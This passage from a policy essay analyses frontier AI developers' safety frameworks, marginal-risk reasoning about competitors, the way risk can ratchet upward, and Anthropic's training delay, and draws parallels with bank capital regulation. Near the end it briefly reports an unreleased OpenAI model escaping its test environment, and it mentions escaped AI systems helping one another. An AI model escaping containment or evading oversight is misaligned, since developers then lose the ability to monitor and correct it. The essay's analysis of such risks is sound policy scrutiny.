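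The flexibility is already in force, but outside judges are mostly not in place. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its risk reports. It requires a full external review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, it must arrange an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. Ordinarily, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

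Outsiders can often see that a developer has left out a protection and put nothing in its place, even if they can't tell whether a method has a 3% or a 10% chance of failing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, describes each of twelve published frameworks as "a distinct approach to AI risk management" and records which of nine common elements each one contains. Anthropic's framework at the time had all nine. Cohere's had four: protection of model files, safeguards on released models, arrangements for accountability and a plan for updates. It had no thresholds for dangerous abilities, no conditions for halting release or development, no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests and no testing schedule.

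Cohere's framework addresses some dangers that most others leave out, such as insecure code. Those may be sensible priorities for a company whose models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. But as protection against a catastrophe, the framework is mostly a shorter version of Anthropic's.

Outsiders have more trouble judging a developer that replaces a protection with something else. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more than most developers on numerical test scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. A fixed score leaves managers less room to explain away a bad result. But a dangerous model can score low if nobody tries hard to bring out its abilities, and neither company's framework includes a commitment to do so. To decide whether this approach is worse or just different, an outsider would need to know how well the scores predict real danger.

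Assessors who work inside a company have a better chance of recognising a sound method that looks odd from outside, and a developer with a weak method has little reason to invite them in. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### How variety makes a careless developer harder to spot

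Researchers can favour a variety of methods and still criticise a particular developer's method, just as a doctor who approves of several drugs for high blood pressure can object when a patient takes none of them. METR, for example, published the gaps in the frameworks it called distinct.

Approving of many methods can still make a critic's task harder, as it would for a court applying a negligence rule. The critic must show that a company's own method is inadequate, not just that it differs from the common one, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

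Suppose ten of 100 developers are careless and avoid the common method because it is expensive. When experts favour a single method, only five of the 90 careful developers use something else. Ten of the 15 developers with unusual methods are then careless, so an unusual method is a strong warning sign. If experts begin to encourage variety and 45 careful developers use other methods, only ten of the 55 developers with unusual methods are careless, or 18%. An unusual method is now a much weaker warning sign, even though the careless developers have changed nothing.

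Inspections help, but they need to be much more accurate when variety is common. Suppose inspectors examine every developer that uses an unusual method, and flag 80% of the careless ones and mistakenly flag 20% of the careful ones. When experts favour one method, the inspectors flag eight careless developers and one careful one, so 89% of their accusations are right. When experts encourage variety, they flag eight careless developers and nine careful ones, and a careless developer can point out that most of the accused companies are innocent. To be right 89% of the time again, the inspectors would have to cut their false alarm rate from 20% to about 2%.

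The real industry has far fewer leading developers than the example, and critics can study each one individually, so the effect is probably weaker.

### Ethics shopping

People who work on AI ethics have worried about a similar problem. By 2019, organisations had published more than 70 sets of AI ethics recommendations in two years. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, warned that this had created a market in which companies could go "ethics shopping", which he defined as choosing, adapting or revising principles to justify existing behaviour instead of improving it to meet a public standard. Wagner (2018) had already used the term in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*.

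A shopper in this sense decides what to do first and looks for a principle to fit it afterwards. This differs from an honest choice between standards, but outsiders see only the result, which may look the same. Floridi argued that when companies follow incompatible standards, the public can't easily compare them or hold them to account. He conceded that much of the variety was in wording rather than content, but thought that loose wording made the problem possible by letting companies interpret it to suit themselves. His remedy was a clear, shared public standard, and he recommended the European Union's ethics guidelines, which were written by an expert group he belonged to. He expected such a standard to make shopping at least more obvious, if not harder.

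Floridi describes a risk but does not document a company that chose its principles this way. Safety methods are also more expensive to adopt than ethical principles. Any company can endorse fairness for free, but a company that adopts an unusual way of monitoring its models has to build it.

Written commitments are closer to what Floridi had in mind. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed a Chinese set of safety commitments, and Mistral has signed the commitments from the Seoul summit, but none of the four has published its own framework. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as "generic". Signing lets a company associate itself with a standard without specifying what it will do.

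### How much discretion can a framework leave?

A developer has little need to look for a lenient standard if its own framework lets it decide case by case. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) obliges the company to do. They sorted its provisions by strength, from those that only allow an action, through those that encourage or request it, to those that demand it and leave no way around it. They found that the framework requests safety measures but does not demand any.

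They also compared the framework with a list of 24 categories of AI risk compiled at MIT. The framework requests some evaluation in three categories (those concerning chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself) and some research in three more. Evaluating the other 18 is optional for OpenAI.

The framework gives most of the power to OpenAI's chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person appoints the internal safety advisory group, decides how much to spend on carrying out the framework, and can reject the group's advice or act without it. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

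The conclusion that the framework guarantees nothing is less damning than it sounds, because Coggins and colleagues count a provision as a demand only if nobody can work around it. No company's voluntary policy could pass that test. They also argue that OpenAI encourages the release of medium-risk models by dropping the "low" and "medium" levels from the framework. OpenAI said it dropped them because they had played no part in its decisions. The finding about the chief executive's power is more useful, because OpenAI could have written that rule differently. The Future of Life Institute has since recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the advisory group.

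*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticizes the framework and identifies a gap that matters more for the argument about cover. The sections on safeguards do not state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without such a requirement, a company can present a weak safeguard as sufficient, and a critic has no standard to judge it by.

Developers given discretion do not necessarily neglect safety, however. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking and therefore needed stronger safeguards. A month earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that wanted only the cheapest defensible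 method would be unlikely to have accepted that expense. But OpenAI acted just after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the episode is weaker evidence of how OpenAI uses its discretion when nothing has gone wrong.

### Developers who defend a different approach

Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok has fewer restrictions than some of its competitors, which Elon Musk says makes it a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The idea deserves consideration because a developer that trains a model to avoid awkward answers may teach it to misstate its conclusions, and people can't safely rely on a model that does this. But honesty protects against only some dangers, since an honest model can also give accurate instructions for making a weapon. xAI itself accepts that some answers are unacceptable. When Grok answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved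 the death penalty, the company's engineering chief called it a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had fixed it.

Truth-seeking also can't explain everything that xAI leaves out. xAI released Grok 4 without test results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*), and publishing them would not have made the model any less truthful.

Musk gave a different defence in February 2026, after members of xAI's safety team had left. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee had said Musk was trying to make Grok "more unhinged". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk replied that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". He said his companies Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either.

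He has a point about organisation. Managers with a deadline can ignore a separate safety department, while engineers who answer for the safety of their own work may catch faults sooner. But cars and rockets usually fail visibly, and outside agencies regulate both. Making everyone responsible for safety is also a way to organise work, not a safety method. xAI's framework doesn't settle which tests its engineers must run or who can stop a release, and the approach would be easier to judge as an alternative if it did.

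Musk accepts some outside judgement. In July 2026 he proposed that leading AI companies review one another's models before release, with government as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026). If the reviewers could publish their findings, any developer, including xAI, would find it harder to pass off a weak method as merely a different one.

Meta's case for open release describes a more distinct method. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models are inherently safer because many people can examine them and no single company holds all the power. He was making a general case for openness, not answering a particular criticism about catastrophes. His reasoning works well for ordinary software, where strangers find a fault and the maintainers send everyone a fix, but less well for AI models that anyone can download, because the developer can't fix copies that people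 already have. In July 2025 Zuckerberg narrowed the argument, writing that Meta would need to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks" and careful about which models it releases openly.

Z.ai comes closest to using scientific uncertainty as a defence. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal strategy for the most extreme risks but has not published one, and that "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". The uncertainties are real, and a company may reasonably hesitate to publish a plan it expects to change. But Anthropic faces the same uncertainty and has published nine versions of its policy since 2023.

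The institute's reviewers also criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity". This is the reviewers' description, not a defence the companies offered, but relying on government could be defended because a law with penalties may protect the public better than a voluntary promise that a company can withdraw. For loss of control over advanced AI, however, the institute lists only speeches and broad guidance from the Chinese government, and no binding rules.

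In these statements, Musk appeals to truthfulness and good engineering, Zuckerberg to openness, and Z.ai to uncertainty. None of them appeals to researchers' support for using many different methods.

### Do careless developers need cover?

Several of the lowest-ranked developers have not described a safety method that outsiders could approve of by mistake, so approving of many methods does little to protect the four companies without a published framework from criticism. Mistral's leaders tend to play down the danger itself, according to the Future of Life Institute, and a company that doubts the danger has no need to defend an unusual method of guarding against it. A company that has not described its methods may still have some. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs as they appear. But researchers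 can hardly have given cover to methods they did not know about.

A careless company can also ignore its own rules without offering any theory to justify doing so. The headline of Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* indicates that Grok 4 was not the only case at xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that a former engineer, Devin Kim, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety problems. If the allegation is true, xAI silenced a critic without having to answer him.

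Cover is more useful to a company that wants the respect of researchers, customers and regulators, so it may do its harm among the more careful developers. In the example with one developer at 15%, suppose the developer with a 1% risk adopts a respectable but weaker method, and its risk rises to 3%. The total risk rises from 16.4% to 18.1%, although the least careful developer has changed nothing.

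Advocates of variety can fairly reply that they never approved of such a switch. Dung and Mai want developers to combine methods that fail in different circumstances, which means adding protections. Hedden and Raghavan's case for variety depends on the alternatives being as good as the common choice. A developer that cited either argument to defend a weaker method would have to leave out its condition. An audience that had not read the work might not notice the omission, but the researchers could object without contradicting themselves.

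Lawmakers have come closer to approving of many methods without that condition. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches matters such as danger thresholds, but it lets the developer define those thresholds. A developer can therefore write an undemanding framework and truthfully report that it follows the law. The European Union's code of practice is more specific and asks developers for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

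### What would show that approval changed a developer's conduct?

A convincing case would need evidence that a developer weakened or refused a protection, and that it would have acted otherwise if outsiders had insisted on one method. The best evidence would be internal messages, such as one from a manager arguing that critics could not object because experts favour different approaches. Lawsuits such as Kim's could make such messages public, although his allegations concern neglect and not the choice of a method. Without such documents, researchers could compare similar developers under permissive and specific rules to see whether only those under permissive rules cut their protections.

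No public evidence of either kind appears to exist. The closest evidence is the history of Anthropic's policy, which has become less prescriptive over time. In October 2024 the company replaced some fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities, with more general requirements. In 2026 it rewrote the policy around arguments for safety. Anthropic gained discretion as it came to doubt that it could specify methods in advance. But it attributed the 2024 changes to immature testing and fast-moving research, and did not cite any benefit of variety. Outside approval also did not shield the 2026 rewrite from criticism. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

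California's law could provide a better test. The institute reports that as American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks. OpenAI (2026) also issued a separate document on legal compliance in May, and wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. So the freedom to describe their own approach has not led these companies to publish less. To learn whether it has led them to take fewer precautions, researchers would have to compare the tests and safeguards each company used before and after the law took effect. That comparison would be harder to interpret because the European rules arrived at about the same time. If a developer dropped a safeguard and cited the law's flexibility to justify it, that would be much stronger evidence of cover than anything now on record.

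## Does a careless competitor give careful developers a reason to do less?

A developer can concede that its safeguards are weaker than others' and still argue that improving them would achieve little, because a competitor already offers an equally capable model with even weaker protection. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which judges a model by the risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. The weakest-link argument began as a complaint about the least careful developer, but this reasoning makes it an excuse for all the others. On the island, a family with a high stretch of wall would point to its neighbour's low one and stop paying for repairs, much as the economists' models predict.

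Measuring risk against a baseline is reasonable. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate a model's total risk reliably, but a company can often tell whether a new model makes an attack easier than before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), calls the approach sensible in general. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in 2023, or the company's own previous model. European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than existing ones. Using a competitor as the baseline is much less common. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

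### When extra protection really is wasted

Marginal-risk reasoning can be sound when the danger is deliberate misuse. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and a careful company and a careless one have models equally able to provide it. If the terrorist knows that the careless company's model will answer, and can switch to it without any difficulty, the careful company's refusals protect nobody. The risk then depends only on the weaker safeguard, as in a strict weakest-link structure.

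Williams and colleagues doubt that real cases are so simple. An attacker may not know which model is the least protected and may try the most famous one instead. Switching models can also be difficult, for example from a chatbot on a company's website to an open model that the attacker has to run on their own computers. The reasoning also holds only if a second unprotected model gives the attacker nothing new. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone.

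The case for doing less is weaker still for accidents. If two chatbots give harmful medical advice, more people receive it than if only one does. The case is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, because each company's model adds its own chance of disaster and several escaped systems might help one another by exchanging code.

This reasoning can mislead because a careless competitor makes the risk another developer adds look small but hardly reduces it. In the industry with one developer at 15% and four at 1% or less, suppose the developer at 1% relaxes its safeguards and its risk doubles to 2%. If the risks are independent, the total rises from 16.4% to 17.3%, an increase of only about a twentieth. Without the careless developer, the total would have risen from 1.7% to 2.7%, an increase of more than half. Yet the added risk is nearly the same, at 0.8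 percentage points with the careless developer and 1.0 without it.

### Six companies that compared themselves with competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk from competitors' models.

| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
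| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer had a model with highly dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if its model could do nothing meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophe scenario would not happen without that particular model |
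| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model adds materially to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons in any detail. Both argued that when a competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, keeping their own does little to reduce total risk. Meta's test could be the most permissive of the six. On a literal reading, if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither model would be critical, because an attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applies the test in practice. Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, when it wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the provision on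 security.

To use such a provision properly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. None of the frameworks explained how. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

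Judging a competitor's safeguards is harder when developers use different methods. Williams and colleagues point out that filtering, training on human ratings and training on written principles can work differently and still protect equally well. A company that finds no filter on a competitor's model may overlook the protection provided by the model's training, conclude that the competitor is careless, and relax its own safeguards, which it already has a commercial reason to do. A variety of methods can therefore do harm even if no developer uses it to excuse a weak one.

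Marginal-risk reasoning may also fail in court. Suppose a worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a fatal disease. No single owner could have saved the worker by being careful, but in some jurisdictions all five would be liable. A company that recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

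Williams and colleagues recommend that nobody accept comparison with competitors as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, though they don't propose banning it. The European Union's code of practice appears to permit comparison with open models for security measures, but it is unclear whether the code permits comparison with competitors for other safety measures.

### OpenAI's conditions

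OpenAI introduced its clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. To use it, the company must rigorously confirm that another developer has a model with a "High" or "Critical" level of some dangerous ability and no comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Finally, it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

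Critics, including Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). The conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly lowering its safety standards to a competitor's level. But being safer than the least careful developer is a low bar, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as "comparable" or "meaningful".

The clause is probably still in force. OpenAI was already revising the framework when it classified Astra as "Critical" in September 2026, but it applied the existing version and linked to the April 2025 update. It does not appear to have published a replacement since, so outsiders can't yet know whether the new version will keep the clause.

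### How two developers can ratchet the risk upward

Suppose two developers each run a risk of about 2%, for a total of 4%. Each allows itself to relax a safeguard if this raises the total by no more than a tenth, reasoning that the other's model would be dangerous anyway. The first developer relaxes a safeguard to save time, and the total rises to 4.4%. The second can now point to a riskier competitor, and it may add a tenth of 4.4%. If they keep taking turns, the total reaches 10.4% after ten decisions in all, although each adds less than one percentage point. If both had measured the combined increase against the original 4%, they would have had to stop at 4.4%.

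Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, because each step seems too small to notice. They also describe a faster version, in which one developer abandons a precaution and the rest follow at once to stay competitive.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than its competitor would stop the ratchet if developers could measure each other's risk exactly. Two developers at 2% would both have to stay at that level. But suppose each overestimates the other's risk by half, and relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is a tenth below its estimate of the other's. The first developer thinks its competitor is at 3%, so it moves to 2.7%. The second then thinks the first is at about 4%, so it moves to 3.6%. After one more decision each, they are at 4.9% and 6.6%, and their combined risk has risen from 4% to 11.2%. At every step, the developer that relaxed its safeguards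 could sincerely say it was still the safer of the two.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy around the problem of competitors in February 2026. The company now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the earlier commitment, because since October 2024 the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

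In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also argues that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

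OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards that no longer reduce the total risk by much, whereas Anthropic's argument concerns influence. A careful developer that stops may leave the field to a careless one. Whether that makes things worse depends on whether every developer's care matters or only the winner's. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic, supposes for illustration that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if another developer does. If only the winner's care matters, and Anthropic and one competitor are equally likely to win, the risk of a bad outcome is 30%, rising to 40% if Anthropic drops out. But if each of the two could cause a disaster independently, the risk is 52%, falling to 40% if Anthropic drops out.

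In the independent case, Anthropic could still justify staying if its research and example made the other developer safer. They would have to cut that developer's risk from 40% to below 25% to offset the risk Anthropic adds.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to promote the recommendations, but it doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. This separation makes little difference for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard for those models anyway.

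The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that a developer with such a system make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, even users backed by the most powerful states or malicious insiders with full access. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish the findings for outside review. It could do all of this and still not meet the standard it recommends.

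Anthropic (2026) defended the separation when it announced the change. It had managed its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but thought some later ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model files from the world's most capable hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

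An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
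| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match its performance, but not necessarily delay |

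Anthropic's commitment to match a better protection suits methodological diversity, because Anthropic can match the protection's performance with a different technique. But no commitment to delay covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or close behind. Anthropic promises to wait only while it leads, and to match safe competitors only if all competitors are safe, so one careless competitor could release it from both promises. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to.

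The policy requires Anthropic to be open about marginal-risk reasoning. The company must acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and still goes ahead, partly because of what competitors are doing, it must compare its models and protections with theirs in its risk report and explain how the comparison affected the decision. In the same report, it must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

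These rules protect against the ratchet better than OpenAI's clause does, because regular reports on absolute risk should reveal any rise in the total. They help less against misjudgement, because Anthropic itself compares its safeguards with its competitors', and the board and the trust may have no independent way to check the comparison.

### A moving goalpost or a race to the top?

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index criticised leading companies for weakening their pledges to pause, calling this a "moving goalpost". A pledge to pause is most useful when keeping it would be expensive. If a company can rewrite the pledge as that moment approaches, competitors have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic says it changed its policy openly, before its models reached the levels in question, because it no longer believed it could meet the requirements alone. That is more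 honest than keeping a promise on paper and breaking it later, but it confirms the reviewers' point that the promise was not firm.

Commercial pressure is part of the defence. Williams and colleagues quote Holden Karnofsky, who in 2024 described a "high-stakes, global technology race" in which a company may not want to bear costs that its competitors avoid. None of the six frameworks gave this as a reason.

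Amodei offers a more hopeful defence, the "Race to the Top". A company that builds AI carefully can publish its safety techniques for others to adopt, and its good practices can attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt the same practices. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that made the difference. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He says the effect is stronger when Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

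Some evidence supports his view. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies have since added comparable filters against requests for help with biological weapons. But permission to do less may spread the same way. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and the other five companies first published theirs between February and April 2025. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, and some of their wording was quite different.

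The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic induces its competitors to race there too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he does not think the improvement in other companies' practice is worth the extra speed. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set a good example from second place. He likes the idea about job candidates but suspects that some may name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how important that practice is.

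Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that Anthropic influences its competitors, but disagree about how much safer and how much faster it makes them, and whether the resulting standard could prevent a catastrophe. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic's influence has reduced another developer's risk, so nobody knows whether the reduction is close to the drop from 40% to 25% in the example above.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

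In November 2026 Anthropic restrained itself without assurance that its competitors would do the same. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks would give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its files, and that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models' abilities to alignment projects.

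A sceptical commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those six weeks, but the transfer of staff is harder to explain as part of an ordinary schedule.

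The AI Futures Project estimated how long the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports that the median in the group's model is only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The model assumes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can keep improving their methods and using existing models, so starting a run six weeks late need not set the company back six weeks. Because the figure combines this effect with whatever competitors contribute, it cannot show how competitors would respond or whether they make one company's restraint pointless.

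A waiting period that restricts research directly has a larger effect in the same model. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if developers kept to this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

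These estimates leave out how much safer the delay makes Anthropic's own model. If the extra work cut one developer's risk from 1% to 0.5% in the unequal industry, the total risk would fall from 16.4% to 16.0%, even if the work didn't postpone any dangerous capability. This benefit doesn't depend on competitors slowing down, although it could shrink if they sped up to take advantage of the delay.

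OpenAI had already paused frontier training that August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The company admitted that it had underestimated what the model could do and so had not been monitoring it. In September it further delayed its most powerful models, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

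OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, accepted delays within four months of each other while less careful competitors remained in the race. This counts against the prediction that careful developers will always lower their standards to match the least careful. But OpenAI acted after a frightening failure of its own, and Anthropic's delay lasted weeks, while its lead over Chinese competitors is measured in months. Neither company has yet had to choose between a long pause and losing its lead to a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for.

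## What happened in other fields when firms could choose their own methods?

AI companies have published safety frameworks only since 2023, so their record is too short to show what careless firms do when they can choose their own methods. Banks, listed companies, doctors and factories have had similar freedom for longer, because regulators or judges decided that one method would not suit everyone. German banks used that freedom to report less risk than they were taking, while many American factories that wrote their own pollution plans came to pollute less.

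### Banks that measured their own risk

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Regulators require a minimum amount because governments tend to rescue failing banks, which tempts owners to take too much risk. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, agreed on a simple rule that sorted loans into broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a solid manufacturer as for one to a struggling start-up, and it could charge the start-up more interest.

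A second agreement, Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to tie the capital a bank needed more closely to its risk. Banks could either keep a standard calculation much like the old one or use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines how German banks used this choice. Only 45 of 1,603 banks adopted internal models, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had used it for at least three years, and the bank then had to check it every year.

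Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank estimated default risk for all its company loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the approved groups. Behn and colleagues looked for firms that had borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement, and compared the banks' estimates of the chance that the firm would default in the next year. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital a bank needed for a loan to a typical firm by 12.5% to 17.5%.

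The same pattern appears in the averages for all 45 banks from 2008 to 2012. The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts when a bank calculates how much capital it needs.

| | Loans under internal models | Loans still under the standard calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
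| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew the real risk. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

When a loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate for that borrower did not change significantly, so banks did not simply lower their figures once the figures began to matter. But the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models less accurate, much as an exam becomes a worse measure of learning once teachers teach to it. They do not describe the larger error as fraud. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, so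 a bank could have a more advanced method than its competitors and still understate its risk.

The understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital and among banks short of capital. It was also greater under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the formula themselves. It was smaller for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could compare the bank's figure with the rating. That last result is suggestive at best, since only 0.1% of the firms had one.

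This case is the closest parallel to the claim that approving of many methods gives careless firms cover. The rules invited banks to use different models, so nobody could object to a model merely because it was unusual. A bank asked why it held so little capital could give the respectable answer that its supervisor had approved the model. But the study measures what banks did with their discretion, not how they justified it. It also does not show that any bank failed as a result, or weigh the lost protection against the benefits of extra lending.

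### One portfolio, many answers

Supervisors also asked banks to assess the same hypothetical investments, to find out how much of the difference between banks came from their methods rather than their assets. For the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), 15 banks calculated the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Their results differed substantially, though about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors had applied to them.

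Later that year, 17 banks repeated the exercise with more realistic investments. According to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the capital required for the largest portfolio ranged from €6.3 million at one bank to €19.7 million at another. Setting the supervisors' multipliers to the same value left that range unchanged. When the committee recalculated one common measure of risk using the same three technical assumptions for each bank, such as how many years of price data to use, the variation fell by only about a third.

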